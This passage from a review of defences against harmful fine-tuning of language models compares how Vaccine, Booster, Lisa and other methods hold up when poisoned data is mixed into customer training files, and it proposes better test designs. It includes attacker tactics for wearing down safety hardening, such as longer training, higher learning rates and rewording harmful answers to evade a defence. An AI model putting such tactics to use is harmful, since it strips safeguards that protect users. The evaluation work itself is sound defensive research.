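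If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and each of two defences gets k runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/k). In the September 2026 comparison, σ averaged about 3 points for film reviews at p = 50%. With three runs of each defence, the standard error is 2.4 points, so a real difference of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the error to one point would take 18 runs of each defence.

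Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. This raised harmfulness much less than training on the answers supplied with the datasets, so most of the damage came from the content of the data rather than from fine-tuning itself. Another of their tests suggests that compliance rates can overstate harm. As training went on, Llama fulfilled more unsafe requests, but the average toxicity of its answers to hate speech requests changed little. In Mistral, toxicity rose as well.

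### Tests by other groups

Papers disagree partly because researchers choose different tests. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) looked at 24 defences published within about a year and found that over 60% had been tested on a unique combination of datasets. They built a toolkit for running defences under the same conditions and demonstrated it on Llama-2-7B-chat, with seven tasks and poison ratios of 0%, 5% and 30%.

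On clean files, Lisa did worse than ordinary LoRA training. Its models failed to refuse up to 39% of harmful requests, compared with 12% to 25% for ordinary LoRA and Vaccine. Lisa did better than both when 30% of the data was poisoned. On Alpaca, its models then failed to refuse 18.6% of harmful requests, compared with 38.5% for both Vaccine and ordinary training. Vaccine slowed the damage when 5% of the data was poisoned, but its advantage largely disappeared by 30%.

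Most customers are probably honest, so Lisa's result on clean files matters at least as much as its result under attack. The appliance firm would get a less safe assistant because its provider was guarding against someone else. However, the refusal counts are crude, because Hossain and colleagues counted any answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list that includes the word "illegal". An answer that warned a shopper that something was illegal and then explained how to do it would count as safe.

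*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own tests on smaller models, found modest benefits. With 200 harmful examples mixed into 2,000 film reviews, Lisa lowered the harmful score from 89.0 to 78.5 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 90.0 to 77.5 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 5% of a 5,000-example file poisoned, SaLoRA reduced the share of requests that the Llama model did not refuse from 96% to 84%, and the Qwen model's share from 94% to 88%.

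These models were too harmful for any provider to deploy, with or without the defence. Accuracy on the film reviews was also only 53% to 55% in the Lisa tests, close to guessing between two labels, which suggests a fault in the training or the scoring. These results are therefore weak evidence of how Lisa would perform in a working service.

Two other 2026 studies tested hardened models against attackers who hold the weights, a harsher threat than a provider faces when it runs the training itself. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied seven alignment-stage defences to three 8-billion-parameter models. For each model and attack, the study searched 40 combinations of training settings for the one that did the most harm without lowering general knowledge by more than 10%. This limit excludes models that comply with everything but have become incoherent.

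Four of the defences, including Booster, left average harmfulness on two of the models within 0.04 of the undefended level, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two others, one of them a variant of Vaccine, badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still failed to prevent much of the harm. *TamperBench* does not promote a new defence, although one of its authors had earlier helped develop a method it tests.

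In a smaller experiment more relevant to fine-tuning services, *TamperBench* limited the attack to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, then tuned the defences against it. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it lowered harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defence, tuned or untuned.

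The tuned versions also usually lost less general ability than the untuned ones. Default settings can therefore make a defence look worse than it is, which is a reason to doubt the poor results for Vaccine and Booster in the September 2026 comparison. The weaker attack also suggests that a provider could prevent some harm by limiting training. The researchers reduced the training steps and the share of harmful data together, so the experiment does not show how much either change achieves alone.

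*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences, again including Vaccine and Booster, against an attacker who keeps training. The researchers built each defence into four chat models, then trained each defended model for three epochs on 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than before the attack. At the highest learning rate on Llama-3.1-8B, the defended models' final harmfulness was within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The clearest exception to these poor results was a method called VAA, which kept one model's harmfulness low throughout.

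Training exposed these models to harmful examples 27,000 times, counting repeats. A customer's file of 1,000 examples with p = 5% would give only 1,000 such exposures over 20 epochs. The results are strong evidence that hardening wears off, but they do not show that it does so within an ordinary customer's fine-tuning job.

Wang and colleagues report that hardened models still learned harmful behaviour within a few fine-tuning steps. They had reason to stress this weakness, because their own method, Panacea, repairs a model after training. The PATCHER paper, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, also proposes a rival method and reports similar failures. Its tests paired three harmful datasets with three sets of test prompts and updated all the weights of a small Qwen model. Vaccine did no better than ordinary alignment in any of the nine combinations,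 and Booster did worse in six.

Because these groups agree, a single biased comparison is unlikely to explain the poor results for Vaccine and Booster. Either method might still help a provider that uses LoRA, limits the number of steps and tunes the defence to its own model.

### What a convincing test would need

A useful test would start with a model that its developer has aligned for commercial use, without adding a short alignment stage that may undo some of that work. Outsiders can run this test on defences that act during or after the customer's fine-tuning, using a chat model with published weights. For defences that change the alignment stage, a commercial provider would have to run the test or give researchers access to its training process.

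The test should vary the size of the file and the number of poisoned samples separately. Researchers still often fix the size. For example, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a broad survey with its own experiments, uses 1,000 examples by default and varies only the share of harmful ones. A better design would put 0, 10, 50 and 250 poisoned samples into files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Training on each file for the same number of epochs, and again for the same number of steps, would show whether extra clean data or extra training explains any difference.

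Such a test is practical for small models. In the *Booster* experiments, 20 epochs on 1,000 examples took about six minutes, so 100,000 examples would take about ten hours. All 12 combinations would take about 44 hours per seed, or 220 hours for five seeds. By comparison, the *SafeTuneBed* demonstration used roughly 200 hours on one processor. Testing nine methods this way would take about 2,000 hours, not counting the second set of runs with equal steps. That is a lot of computing time for a university group but little for a company that sells fine-tuning.

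Comparisons should use tasks that customers would pay to have a model learn. In the September 2026 comparison, Llama-3.1-8B classified 99.5% of the film reviews correctly before any alignment or fine-tuning, so nobody would pay to fine-tune it for that. The appliance firm's chats would make a better test because the model does not already know the error codes, and some good answers mention gas, blades or caustic soda. Researchers could measure whether the assistant learned the codes, gave safe advice about gas hobs, and still answered harmless questions about knives.

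Attackers in the test should know which defence they face. *Beyond Average Safety* takes the provider's refusals, the poisoned samples and the test prompts all from BeaverTails. Its chance constraint applies only to the provider's refusals, so an attacker who knew this could choose a kind of harm they do not cover. Antibody gives less weight to answers to which the model assigns a low probability, so an attacker could reword harmful answers until an open copy of the model assigned them a higher one.

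Small changes to the training setup can affect how well a defence performs, even without a clever attacker. According to Zloczower and colleagues, earlier work by Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences for open-weight models, RepNoise and TAR, and found that changing the random seed, the training code, the learning-rate schedule or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. A provider can rule out some of these changes by fixing the settings itself. It should then test the defence at the highest learning rate and the largest number of steps it will offer, including any further jobs that start from an already fine-tuned model.
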